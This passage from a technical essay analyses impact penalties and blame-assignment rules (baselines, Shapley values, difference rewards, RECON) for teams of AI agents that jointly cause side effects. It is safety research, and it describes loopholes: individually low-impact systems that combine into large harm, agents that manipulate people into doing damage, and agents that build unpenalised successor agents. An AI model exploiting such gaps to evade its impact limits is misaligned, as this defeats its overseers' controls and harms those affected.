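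Both inaction baselines prevent interference by treating everyone else's behaviour as part of the background. That is right for the sushi, because the customer is entitled to eat. In a team, though, the background includes the other members' share of the harm. Let $\pi_i$ be agent $i$'s policy and $\pi_{-i}$ the policies of all the others. The two comparisons a designer would naturally make for agent $i$ are

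$$(\pi_i, \varnothing_{-i}) \ \text{against} \ (\varnothing_i, \varnothing_{-i}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ \text{against} \ (\varnothing_i, \pi_{-i})$$

A designer can test an agent alone or remove it from a group of working agents, but both tests can miss collective harm.

### Twenty pumps and one reservoir

Suppose twenty pumps each draw 4 units of water from a reservoir that holds 100. The reservoir refills by itself while the level is above 30, but if the level falls below 30, it collapses and never recovers.

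| Comparison | Level with the pumps running | Baseline level | Harm revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pump against none | 96 | 100 | None |
| Twenty pumps against nineteen | 20 | 24 | None, because the reservoir collapses either way |
| Twenty pumps against none | 20 | 100 | Collapse |

If one pump runs alone, the reservoir stays healthy and every level is still reachable, so the pump's relative reachability penalty is zero without discounting. Removing one pump from the full group leaves 24 units instead of 20. Healthy levels are unreachable from both, so losing the reservoir again adds nothing to the penalty. Every pump therefore passes both tests, even though the pumps together deplete the reservoir.

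The stepwise baseline does no better. If each pump draws one unit per round, the level falls from 100 to 80, 60, 40 and 20. If one pump had paused in the last round, the level would have fallen to 21 instead of 20.

Idling any three pumps would also reveal the harm, since the other seventeen leave 32 units, but a designer who does not know the threshold would not know to idle three. Near the threshold, blame is as ambiguous as it was in the corridor. With eighteen pumps running, the level is 28 and each pump is penalised for the entire loss, but with twenty running, no pump is penalised.

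Pumps that learn from such penalties can settle into either of two stable patterns. Suppose a pump earns some reward for running and a larger penalty for causing a collapse. If seventeen are running, none of the three idle pumps gains by starting, because that would cause a collapse. If all twenty are running, none gains by stopping, because the reservoir collapses anyway. The individual penalties therefore don't move the group from the harmful pattern to the harmless one.

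Making the penalty stronger doesn't help. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the system operates, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This improves on choosing $\lambda$ by trial and error, but if a pump's measured impact is zero, its penalty is still zero however large $\lambda$ is.

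The deviation measure can miss harm even when the baseline is right. Three robots blocking a corridor can back out at any time, so every state remains reachable and the undiscounted penalty is zero. Discounting would count only the few steps the robots need to reverse. The formula omits the worker's delay because reachability and attainable utility both describe what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures indexical. For the corridor, the designers need both a baseline that covers the whole team and a measure that includes the worker's abilities.

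### What a joint baseline costs

A baseline in which every agent is idle has the advantage of needing only one simulation, whereas checking every possible group among twenty pumps would take more than a million.

Finding someone who can run that simulation is difficult. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what happens when it does nothing. In 2020 they let the agent estimate the baseline from its own experience of doing nothing. That works for an agent on its own, but a pump that pauses while the other nineteen keep running will learn that inaction leads to a level of 24. To learn that joint inaction leads to a level of 100, either all the pumps must stop together or someone must have a model of the whole reservoir. A joint baseline therefore requires a central observer, or at least agents that share a model.

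The designers also have to decide what counts as idle, and whether idleness is safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is disastrous for a system driving a car on a motorway. If the pumps supply a town, turning them all off leaves it without water. Comparing the outcome with a world where the pumps are off may still help identify what they caused, but that world is a poor model of how they should behave. A penalty on every change in the water level would also count the 68 units that seventeen pumps draw harmlessly. Lindner and colleagues similarly criticise impact measures in general for penalising the size of a change regardless of whether it is good or bad.

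Although the all-idle baseline and the starting state are identical in the example, the all-idle baseline has the advantage that it does not count outside changes as harm by the agents. Suppose a drought removes 75 units before any pump runs. Compared with the starting state, the pumps appear to have destroyed the reservoir. The all-idle baseline avoids this error because it includes the drought, which would have lowered the level to 25 without the pumps.

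Finally, a joint baseline produces one penalty for the whole team and does not determine how to assign it to individual agents. Suppose the penalty for the collapse is 100. If every pump receives the full penalty, the total is 2,000, but no pump has a reason to stop, because one that stops alone leaves the level at 24 and still receives a penalty of 100. Designers can use the joint baseline to detect the harm, but an individual learner can't use it to work out what to do differently.

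### Two low-impact AIs and one laser

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use the gap between individual and joint impact to get large benefits from individually restricted AI systems. Their asteroid example does this with two AI systems and one laser.

Their general design gives each system the objective $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is its task, $R$ is its impact and $\mu$ is a weight. Impact is the difference between the world in which the system is switched on and the world in which it never was. For the laser, they change the objectives of the two systems, Alice and Bob, so that each considers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds, Alice's coordinate is useless without Bob's, so the laser misses. Alice can therefore supply the correct coordinate and still count as low-impact, and so can Bob, but the laser hits because both are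 in fact on.

The design requires some chance that each system is off, or there would be no worlds to consider in which it is off. That chance must be small, or the laser will probably miss. Each system must also be unable to find out that the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the design fails for robots that can move around and see each other. Such a robot would have to act as if the other were off while observing that it was on, and its behaviour would become undefined.

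They argue that the design still prevents harmful impacts, such as one system hiding something dangerous in its coordinate. This is plausible for damage that one system could do alone. But Alice and Bob would also satisfy their limits if their coordinates together pointed the laser at a city. The result is good because people chose a good task and knew how the two outputs would combine. Nobody has worked out how the pumps' outputs combine, so each pump satisfying its own limit doesn't show that they are safe together.

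Armstrong and Levinstein saw a version of this danger when they considered letting the systems apply a general concept of low impact. One such concept is "nothing happens if the other system is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". This counts as low impact when judged only in worlds where the other system is off. They found no easy way to exclude such concepts.

To address the wider risk that many low-impact systems together have a large impact, they suggest making each system indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. They call this a patch rather than a general solution. It might stop a system from deliberately relying on others to complete a harmful plan. It would not protect the reservoir, because a pump that leaves the other nineteen out of its calculation predicts a level of 96 and keeps running.

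### Interfering with others or letting them do the damage

If ignoring other agents is unsafe, the alternative is to penalise an agent for what the others do. Turner examined both options in *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* (2018), treating people as agents whose choices deserve protection. An agent is "clingy" if it limits its own effects and also prevents other people from having effects.

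In Turner's example, a machine pushes a vase to one side, which puts it within a person's reach, and the person then decides to break it. If the machine had done nothing, the vase would have stayed intact. A penalty based on a simple comparison of these two outcomes therefore penalises the machine for the person's decision. The machine can avoid such penalties by restricting what people are able to do.

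Turner proposes a separate comparison for each step of the machine's plan, between stopping just after the step and stopping just before it. The penalty applies only to effects that the step causes and that also occur in the final outcome. Because of the second condition, the machine is not penalised for pushing a vase off a table and then catching it, even though stopping after the push would have broken the vase. The comparison accounts for how the person would react to each truncated plan, so the machine is no longer penalised for the person's later choice to break the vase.

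This remedy creates the opposite problem. If a machine is not penalised for what people do, it can use threats or persuasion to get them to do damage for it. Turner saw no value-free way to distinguish a machine that forces someone to break a vase at gunpoint from one that takes an ordinary action, after which someone decides to break a vase. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole, in which an agent builds a second agent that the first agent's impact penalty does not cover.

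In the discussion under the post, a commenter questioned whether penalising a machine for people's reactions would lead it to restrict those people. The commenter argued that immobilising people is itself a large effect, so the machine might instead learn to avoid undue influence, which would be desirable. Turner replied that it was unclear how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the machine a strong incentive to offset its own actions. The objection weakens the claim that interference is inevitable, but it depends on a measure that nobody in the exchange knew how to define.

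The reservoir example shows both sides of the dilemma. If each pump is penalised for the whole collapse, a pump can reduce its penalty only by stopping and disabling two others. If each pump is penalised only for the difference it makes, all twenty keep running. No pump has to manipulate others into causing harm, as Turner worried a machine might, because each pump's baseline already includes the damage done by the other nineteen.

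Turner ended the post somewhat pessimistic about finding a concise solution. Turner guessed that any such solution would either restrict what agents know in the imagined comparison or use an equivalent of the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution to a group over every order in which its members could join.

### The considerate agent

*Be Considerate*, by Alamdari and colleagues, addresses the indexical side of the problem. Instead of preserving its own abilities, the learning agent takes account of how well others will be able to do afterwards. Its reward is

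$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2\, F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for the agent's own task and a terminal state is one in which the agent has finished. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are "caring coefficients" for itself and for others. In the main version, $F$ is the expected value of the final state to whoever comes next:

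$$F(s') = \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

Each $V$ is a value function that someone else might have, and $P(V)$ is its probability, so the agent does not have to know exactly who will come next or what they will want. Another version replaces this average with the worst case, and a third counts losses relative to the starting state but not gains.

How the learner weighs its effects on other agents matters when those agents want different things. In one test, six agents want to play with the same doll, and the learner decides where to leave it. If it considers the average effect, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it considers the worst case, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would inconvenience one of the others.

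Alamdari and colleagues tested the main version in a simulated kitchen, where each action loses one point. They compared it with an agent that had no extra reward and one that used a version of Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method without a baseline. The future-task agent also preserved the next cook's task, but assumed that the next cook would have the same abilities as the agent itself. The table gives the extra steps for the learner and then for the next cook, compared with doing the task from the initial state without considering anyone else.

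| Agent | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Future-task method | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Considerate agent | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, an agent with no extra reward leaves the fridge open, and the remaining ingredients spoil. The future-task agent and the considerate agent both take one step to close the door. In Peanut, the next cook has an allergy. The future-task agent has no allergy, so it cleans the kitchen in one step, which is not enough. The considerate agent takes two steps to disinfect it. In Salt, the tall future-task agent puts the salt on a high shelf, so a shorter cook needs an extra step. In Cookies, both agents take one step to turn on an oven they do not need, which saves the next cook two steps.

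The researchers built each kitchen scenario to illustrate one property, so the results demonstrate a mechanism but do not estimate how often it would help. The Peanut and Salt scenarios clearly show why an agent's own abilities are a poor proxy for other people's. The same proxy would fail in the corridor, where waiting harms the worker but not the robots.

A second experiment varied $\alpha_2$ in a grid world inspired by Minecraft. Two agents, one after the other, use tools and materials to make a box in a factory that has only one key. With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the first agent leaves with the key and the second cannot make its box. With a slightly higher $\alpha_2$, the first agent returns the key on its way out, which loses it little or no reward and greatly benefits the second. As $\alpha_2$ rises further, the first agent starts carrying materials to the factory for the second. It loses more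 reward by doing this than the second agent gains, so their average reward falls.

Under the formula, with equal weights and no discounting, the first agent maximises the sum of the two rewards, so no other behaviour can produce a higher average. At $\alpha_2 = 10$, it would give up nine points of its own reward to raise the second agent's by one.

High caring coefficients can also bring back interference. In another test, one agent loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden, which lies on the shortest path to the exit. A learner with a coefficient of 0 for the gardener walks straight through. With a coefficient of 1, it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too. Leaving aside the extra steps, preventing one trespass by the third agent justifies the fence once the coefficient exceeds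 2.5. The fence protects one agent by obstructing another, and designers have to decide whether that is acceptable when they set the coefficients.

The agent may also do harm while trying to help if the method assumes the wrong value functions. Agents may measure reward on different scales, which makes the coefficients hard to set. The learner receives the extra term only when it finishes, so it may prefer never to finish if it expects a large loss at that point. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with the main version of the method if every step gives a negative reward, there is no discounting, and finishing is possible.

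For collective harm, the most important limitation of Alamdari and colleagues' approach is that only one agent learns, while the others follow fixed policies and start only after the learner has finished. In the kitchen example, the learner alone causes the spoiled food and the contamination, and it alone can prevent them. Alamdari and colleagues chose this setup deliberately because in many real settings nobody can compel people to cooperate, so an agent should be able to act considerately without their cooperation. Turner made a similar choice in *Conservative agency with multiple stakeholders* (2021), which extends attainable utility preservation to several people with different interests but still has a single agent acting for them.

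Suppose instead that each of the twenty pumps is a considerate agent, and that a fishery will use the reservoir after they finish. Each pump treats the other nineteen as fixed. The fishery is worth nothing at a level of either 24 or 20, so $F$ is the same whether or not the pump runs, and raising $\alpha_2$ makes no difference. The fishery survives only if at least three pumps stop, so a pump has a reason to stop only if it expects two others to stop.

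## How is a joint penalty divided among the agents?

A single pump or robot cannot learn from a joint penalty what to do differently, so designers divide the penalty among the agents. This step, called credit assignment, gives each agent a penalty that depends only on its own state and action. The problem then splits into a separate MDP for each agent again. Three robots with 100 states and 5 actions each need 1,500 Q-values, and a second set for side effects raises the total to 3,000. A joint table would have 125 million entries.

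The division loses information. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, study teams of language models that learn from one shared reward. They prove that one fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible group only if the agents do not interact. For a collective side effect the proof is short. A robot alone does no harm, so its number must be zero, and zeros cannot add up to a penalty of 10. What a robot adds depends on which robots are already there:

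$$\Delta_{i|S} = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

As before, $v(S)$ is the penalty when only the agents in $S$ are present. If two large shelves are enough to block the corridor, the first robot to enter adds 0 to the penalty, the second adds 10, and the third adds 0. A credit rule reduces these marginal contributions to one number per robot, and the rules differ mainly in which contributions they use.

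The following example compares the rules. Four robots are in the corridor with large shelves, and a fifth is elsewhere in the warehouse. The joint penalty is 10 when two or more large shelves are in the corridor. None of the papers that the rules come from works through this case, so the individual penalties below are new calculations from the published formulas.

### Equal shares

The simplest rule divides the joint penalty equally among the agents. This takes one division and requires no estimate of what would otherwise have happened, and the shares always add up to the joint penalty. In the example, each robot receives a penalty of 2, including the one that is nowhere near the corridor.

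Equal shares also weaken the incentive to prevent the harm. Suppose only two of the five robots are in the corridor and a detour reduces a robot's task reward by 4 points. If one of them goes around, the team loses 4 points but avoids a penalty of 10. That robot's own share of the penalty falls only from 2 to 0, so if that share is subtracted from its task reward, it does better by staying. With 25 robots, its share would be 0.4.

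Designers could instead give every robot the full penalty of 10. A robot that can clear the corridor then has the right incentive, but it will have trouble learning from experience to do so. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, describe this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio. In a large team, the shared score changes mostly because of what the other agents do, so an agent can barely detect the effect of its own action.

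### Removing one agent

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is to subtract from the team's score something that the agent's own action cannot influence. This removes much of the noise and leaves the incentive intact, since any change by the agent that improves its own score improves the team's by the same amount. For a penalty, the resulting difference reward is

$$D_i(s) = R_N(s) - R_N(s_{-i}, c_i)$$

where $s_{-i}$ is the situation of all the other agents and $c_i$ is a default that replaces agent $i$.

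One version, the wonderful life utility, named after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, holds the agent's action at a fixed value. If that value is a null action, this amounts to removing the agent. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an earlier account of the idea, compares the result to the change in the team's score if the agent "had never existed". Wolpert and Tumer relate the utility to endogenising an externality, a technique in economics that makes a decision-maker bear the cost it imposes on others.

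Other defaults can work better than removal. Wolpert and Tumer derive the aristocrat utility, which compares what the agent did with the average of what it might have done. This gives a clearer signal, but the average depends on how often the agent chooses each action, and those frequencies change as the agent learns from the new score. They therefore suggest a fixed default close to the average action, which in practice almost always worked better than the null action.

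Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested these scores on up to 1,000 agents. Each agent decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set, with the aim of making the devices' errors cancel. Agents that learned from the shared score struggled. Agents that used the aristocrat utility did best, outperforming a simple search by up to a factor of twenty in the largest team.

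The difference reward needs only one extra evaluation per agent, but making that evaluation requires enough knowledge of the whole system. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) calls the method potentially impractical for this reason. In the warehouse, a central monitor with a model of the side effects could make these evaluations.

The more serious problem is that the difference reward penalises none of the four robots for blocking the corridor. If we remove any one of them, three large shelves still block it and the penalty stays at 10, so each robot's share is zero.

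If only two robots are in the corridor, either could clear it by leaving, so the difference reward penalises each by the full 10, for a total of twice the joint penalty. If both replan at the same time, both may take the four-point detour, although one detour would have been enough. On the next round, neither sees any harm in the corridor, and both may come back.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* proves a result that explains why the difference reward cannot help the four robots if they are stuck in the corridor under a shared penalty. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent can do better by changing its own action alone. Difference rewards have exactly the same equilibria as the shared reward, at least among patterns without randomisation, because the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's action. Agents may learn faster with the difference reward, but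 they can settle only into the same equilibria.

A comparison that looks only one step ahead can also miss delayed effects. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces one agent's action and uses a learned model to follow its teammates over several steps. This can show, for example, that giving way now helps a teammate later. *MAGIC* uses the result to reward helpful influence, but a similar rollout could trace a delayed side effect. It would still vary only one agent at a time, so four robots in a corridor would still look harmless.

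### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value avoids this blindness by considering groups of every size. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a penalty $v$ and a team of $n$ agents, it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} \Delta_{i|P_i(\sigma)}$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\sigma$ in which the agents could arrive, and $P_i(\sigma)$ is the set of agents that arrive before agent $i$. In the example, the second of the four robots to arrive adds the whole 10. Each of the four is equally likely to be second, so each receives 2.5. The fifth robot never adds anything, so it receives 0.

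This is the only rule under which the charges add up to the joint penalty, agents with the same effect receive the same charge, an agent that never makes a difference receives nothing, and the charge for two penalties combined is the sum of the charges for each. The difference reward is the marginal contribution that agent $i$ makes when it arrives last, which has a weight of $1/n$ in this average.

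The Shapley value divides each Harsanyi dividend equally among the members of its group. Suppose any two of three robots can block a corridor. Each robot belongs to two pairs, each with a dividend of 10, and to one trio with a dividend of −20, so its charge is $5 + 5 - 6.67 = 3.33$, a third of the total penalty.

Even after grouping the orders that put the same agents ahead of agent $i$, designers need $2^{n-1}$ comparisons per agent to calculate the exact Shapley value. For a team of 25 that is 16.8 million, and they would have to repeat the work in every joint state. Rustagi and Saisubramanian classify the Shapley value as unscalable for this reason. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents, also treats the full calculation as intractable and approximates it by the score with an agent minus the score without it. This approximation is the difference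 reward, which would be 0 in the corridor, where the exact Shapley value is 2.5.

Sampling random orders is a more faithful shortcut. In the example, each sampled order puts the whole 10 on one of the four robots, so a single order gives a very noisy estimate of each robot's share. Averaging 100 orders gives a standard error of about 0.43, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,900 orders.

For many side effects, the Shapley values can be computed exactly without sampling. If the penalty depends only on how many robots have a certain feature, then by symmetry the robots with that feature share it equally and the others receive nothing. The logarithmic penalty in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's experiments is a sum of such terms, one for each feature value, so its exact Shapley values take one division per term, provided that an absent robot counts towards none of them. Penalties on small subgroups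 are also easy to divide. If two neighbouring robots make a noise only when both push, each receives half the penalty for it. Exact computation takes exponential time when penalties are irregular and involve many agents at once.

Researchers also use the Shapley value to divide blame in teams of language models. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), a negative Shapley value marks an agent whose actions lower the team's performance. *Who Deserves the Reward?* is less suited to penalties in one respect, because it credits the planning agent with the average of its workers' contributions, counting negative ones as zero.

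Agents may still find a fair division of a collective harm hard to accept. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) cites a theorem that the Shapley value is stable in convex games, where an agent adds more the larger the group it joins. A stable division of a penalty would charge no group more than the harm it would do by itself. Each robot does no harm alone, so a stable division would charge each one nothing, which leaves no way to divide the penalty of 10. Robots with a single owner cannot refuse their shares, but agents that could leave the team would have a reason to do so.

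### Averaging over what the others might do

Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two ways of leaving an agent out of the comparison: deleting it, or keeping it in the system and averaging over the actions its current policy might take, which they call retention. Suppose each of the four robots is still learning and enters the corridor half the time. If robot 1 enters, the probability that at least one of the other three also enters is 7/8, so the expected penalty is 8.75. If it stays out, at least two of the others must enter to block the corridor, and the expected penalty is 5. The average of the two is 6.875, so robot 1 receives a penalty of about 1.9 for entering and an equal reward for staying out.

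The robots can therefore learn to avoid the corridor while they still enter it only some of the time. Once all four always enter, the expected penalty is 10 whatever robot 1 does, so its share of the penalty falls to zero.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that every retention signal has the same expected gradient as the shared reward, where the gradient is the direction in which a small policy change most improves the team's score. Such a signal can therefore help only by reducing noise. In their tests on mathematics problems with nine language-model agents, a signal based on removing one agent sped up learning compared with the shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, no signal was clearly better than the others.

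When contributions are calculated by removing agents, only the contribution of the last agent to arrive is guaranteed to have the right gradient. A Shapley value calculated this way averages that contribution with many others, so it has no such guarantee. This may be an advantage for collective harm. When four robots have settled in the corridor, one robot's departure does not help the worker, so an accurate gradient gives that robot no reason to leave. The corridor opens only if several robots leave, and the Shapley penalty of 2.5 gives each robot a reason to do so.

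### Adding imaginary copies

Another rule, D++, adds agents to the comparison instead of removing them. Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, designed it for tasks that no agent can do alone. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, give the example of a table that takes at least three agents to move. An agent that tries to lift it alone is doing the right thing but gets no reward, and the difference reward doesn't help, since nothing moves with or without that agent. D++ imagines $n$ extra copies of the agent and asks how much they would change the outcome. Written for a penalty, it is

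$$D^{n}_{++}(i) = \frac{R_N(s \text{ with } n \text{ extra copies of } i) - R_N(s)}{n}$$

Dividing by $n$ makes the signal stronger when fewer partners are missing. Setting $n=-1$ recovers the difference reward. The algorithm compares the difference reward with the value for a large number of copies. If the copies don't increase the value, it returns the difference reward. Otherwise, it adds copies one at a time until the value rises. This takes more evaluations than the difference reward but far fewer than the Shapley value.

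Designers who use D++ to divide a penalty have to count harm as a positive quantity, because D++ selects the higher of its two values. If harm were a negative reward, the higher value would be the milder penalty.

In the example, D++ penalises no robot. Adding copies of a robot in the corridor changes nothing because the corridor is already blocked, and copies of the fifth robot would stand elsewhere. Zerbel and Tumer note the same weakness with rewards, where the copies provide no guidance once enough agents are present. They therefore recommend using D++ together with the difference reward, but the difference reward is also zero here.

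D++ can penalise a robot before any harm occurs. A robot alone in the corridor causes no joint penalty, but D++ gives it a penalty of 10 because adding one imaginary copy of it would block the corridor. This could serve as an early warning, but it could also keep every robot out of a corridor that one robot can use harmlessly.

The copies work poorly when the robots differ. If a side effect requires one robot with a shelf and another with a cleaning trolley, adding more shelf-carrying copies will not reveal it. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer address this by letting agents learn which types of imaginary partner produce a useful signal. In a simulated exploration task with several types of rover, this performed over 40% better than choosing partners at random.

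### RECON: blame from counterfactual neighbours

All of these rules came from work on sharing rewards. Rustagi and Saisubramanian designed theirs for side effects and called it RECON, short for Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors. It is part of a four-step procedure:

1. Each robot computes the best policy for its own task and ignores the others.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty when the robots follow these policies together. If the penalty is within a tolerance set by the designers, nothing further happens.
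3. A component called the blame resolver uses RECON to divide the joint penalty, and attaches each robot's share to that robot's own state.
4. Each robot plans again, with its task first and its new penalty second, within the permitted slack.

To divide the penalty, RECON considers how much better each robot could have made things. A robot's counterfactual neighbours are joint states that differ from the actual one only in the harm-related features that this robot controls. For a robot with a large shelf, they are the states in which it has a small shelf or none, while its position and everything about the other robots stay the same. RECON keeps only neighbours that are reachable from the starting state, and finds the one with the lowest penalty:

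$$b_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N(s) - \min_{s' \in s_c^{i,v}} R_N(s')\Big)$$

$$B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\, R_N(s)$$

$s_c^{i,v}$ is the set of reachable neighbours, $R_N^*$ is the largest joint penalty possible in any state, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $B_i$ is the robot's final share of the blame.

The robot's room for improvement is the actual penalty minus the lowest alternative penalty. It is negative if every change the robot could make would increase the penalty, and it lies between $-R_N^*$ and $R_N^*$. Adding $R_N^*$ and halving the result moves it into the range from 0 to $R_N^*$, which prevents negative blame. The second formula then scales the shares so that they add up to the joint penalty.

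Because of the rescaling, a robot with no influence on the penalty has a $b_i$ of half of $R_N^*$, even though its room for improvement is zero. A robot that could have prevented the entire penalty has a $b_i$ of at most $R_N^*$, so RECON never assigns it more than twice the penalty of a robot that had no influence.

In the example, $R_N^*$ is 10. None of the five robots, including the one outside the corridor, can lower the penalty alone, so $b_i$ is 5 for each, ignoring $\epsilon$. RECON therefore gives each robot a penalty of 2, the same as an equal split. The table compares the rules in this case and in one where only two of the five robots are in the corridor.

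| Rule | Four in corridor: each of them | The one elsewhere | Two in corridor: each of them | Each of three elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| D++ | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| RECON | 2 | 2 | 2.86 | 1.43 |

When two robots are in the corridor, RECON penalises them more than the others, but 43% of the penalty still goes to robots elsewhere. This share grows with team size. If two robots out of 25 block the corridor, RECON assigns 0.74 to each of them and 0.37 to each of the other 23, so 85% of the penalty falls on uninvolved robots.

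These penalties can affect behaviour. If a robot is in a distant aisle when the corridor is blocked, it receives a penalty for being in that aisle with that shelf. When it plans again, it may use its slack to avoid the aisle, even though this does not help keep the corridor clear.

Although $R_N^*$ causes this trouble, it is also useful. In the first case, it penalises each of the four robots for taking a large shelf through the corridor, which gives each a reason to look for another way. Without it, all five values of $b_i$ would be practically zero, and the four robots would not be blamed, just as under the difference reward.

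Changing the constant in RECON would not make it assign the four robots a different penalty from the fifth. The formula uses the actual penalty and the lowest penalty that each robot could have achieved by itself, and in the example both numbers are 10 for every robot. Any rule that uses only these two numbers and treats equal inputs equally must assign all five robots the same penalty. To distinguish the fifth robot, a rule must either consider changes to several robots at once, as the Shapley value does, or directly use the fact that the fifth robot is not in the corridor.

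Rustagi and Saisubramanian describe blame as proportional to an agent's ability to reduce harm, so that "agents already making their best efforts are penalized less". They would probably answer that the four robots should be treated alike, since none could have helped alone. They could add that only the ranking matters for choosing which robots should replan, since in their tests they picked those with the most blame. The ranking is correct with two robots in the corridor, but with four it is a five-way tie. It is also hard to describe shares as proportional to ability when everyone gets the same share and nobody has any ability.

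### A penalty that every robot can change

A threshold penalty is a hard test for RECON, so the next example uses a penalty closer to Rustagi and Saisubramanian's logarithmic one. Suppose three of four robots each carry a large shelf, the fourth carries none, and these are the only options. Let the penalty be $10\ln(N+1)$ for $N$ large shelves. The current penalty is 13.86, and the maximum, with four large shelves, is 16.09. These figures are also new calculations.

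| Robot | Penalty if it switched | Room for improvement | $b_i$ | RECON's charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three with a large shelf | 10.99 | 2.88 | 9.49 | 3.72 |
| The one with no shelf | 16.09 | −2.23 | 6.93 | 2.72 |

The robot with no shelf is already doing the best it can. Its penalty is smaller than the others', as promised, but still 73% of theirs. If its present state counted as one of its alternatives, its room for improvement would be zero instead of negative, and its penalty would rise to 3.06. Under the Shapley value, the other three robots would each receive a penalty of 4.62 and this one would receive none.

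For comparison, Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted the difference reward to harm-related features, subtracting the highest penalty among a robot's alternatives, where RECON subtracts the lowest. This produces the smallest charge, although they call it an aggressive assignment of blame. In this example, the robot with no shelf would receive a charge of −2.23, which is a bonus for not making things worse. A robot with a small shelf could also get a bonus for not having picked a large one.

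### Why vary only the harm-related features?

Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that other credit rules assign blame wrongly because they change every feature of a robot's state. They say that moving a robot to a different square gives no information about the harm from several robots carrying large shelves.

This is a good objection to a rule that compares the actual state with a single arbitrary alternative, because that alternative might change the robot's position but not its shelf. It is a weaker objection to a rule that searches for the lowest penalty. If the penalty depends only on the shelves, and the same shelf options are reachable, searching over positions as well would find the same minimum but take longer. On a 15-by-15 grid with three shelf options, each robot would have 675 combinations of position and shelf to search instead of three.

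The restriction also excludes some of the most practical remedies. A robot assigned a large shelf has to carry it eventually, so it would help the worker by waiting outside the corridor or going around. Both options change the robot's position, which the model treats as a local feature and RECON holds fixed. RECON can assign blame for having a large shelf in the corridor, but the robot considers waiting or taking a detour only when it plans again.

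### When the agents change course

RECON's penalties reflect the harm under the robots' original policies, so they may no longer be right once the robots change those policies. Rustagi and Saisubramanian acknowledge this and note that side effects may persist after the robots replan.

Suppose the warehouse has a second corridor that is equally convenient but that no robot has been using. RECON sets every local penalty to zero at the start, and the second corridor's penalty stays at zero because no harm has been recorded there. All four robots are now penalised for using the first corridor but not the second, so they may move to the second and block it instead. Conversely, if three robots leave the first corridor for good, the fourth is still penalised for using it, even though doing so would no longer inconvenience anyone.

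Both errors arise because a robot's local state leaves out where the other robots are. A robot in the same place with the same shelf may be one of four blocking the corridor at one moment and alone there at another. RECON calculates a different blame value for each of these joint states but has only one entry for them. The published pseudocode assigns every value to that entry and does not specify whether to average them, keep the largest, or let the last one overwrite the rest.

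Rustagi and Saisubramanian train a model on the original blame values to predict penalties in situations that the robots have not yet encountered. They reject repeating the whole procedure after each change because it takes a lot of computation and does not guarantee that each round improves on the last. With two corridors, for example, robots that start from fresh penalties every time could keep switching between them indefinitely.

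## Is an agent responsible for harm it could not have prevented alone?

A penalty can change the robots' behaviour without matching what each robot did. If four robots each left a large shelf in a corridor that any two shelves can block, penalising three of the robots would be enough to clear it, even though the fourth did exactly the same thing. But someone investigating the blockage would want to know who caused it and who is to blame.

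Neither of the 2024 methods determines whether such an agent is responsible, so the answers below come from research on causation and accountability, which draws on law and philosophy. The corridor example is not part of that research, so its figures are new calculations. As before, a fifth robot is elsewhere in the warehouse.

### The but-for test

In law, the basic test of causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the action. If robot 1 had stayed out of the corridor, the other three would still have blocked it, so by this test robot 1 did not cause the blockage. The same is true of each of the others. The difference reward is zero for each robot for the same reason.

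It seems unfair to hold an agent responsible for something it had no power to change. But under this test, two robots that together block the corridor stop being causes of the blockage as soon as a third joins them. An agent could therefore escape responsibility by making sure others do the same.

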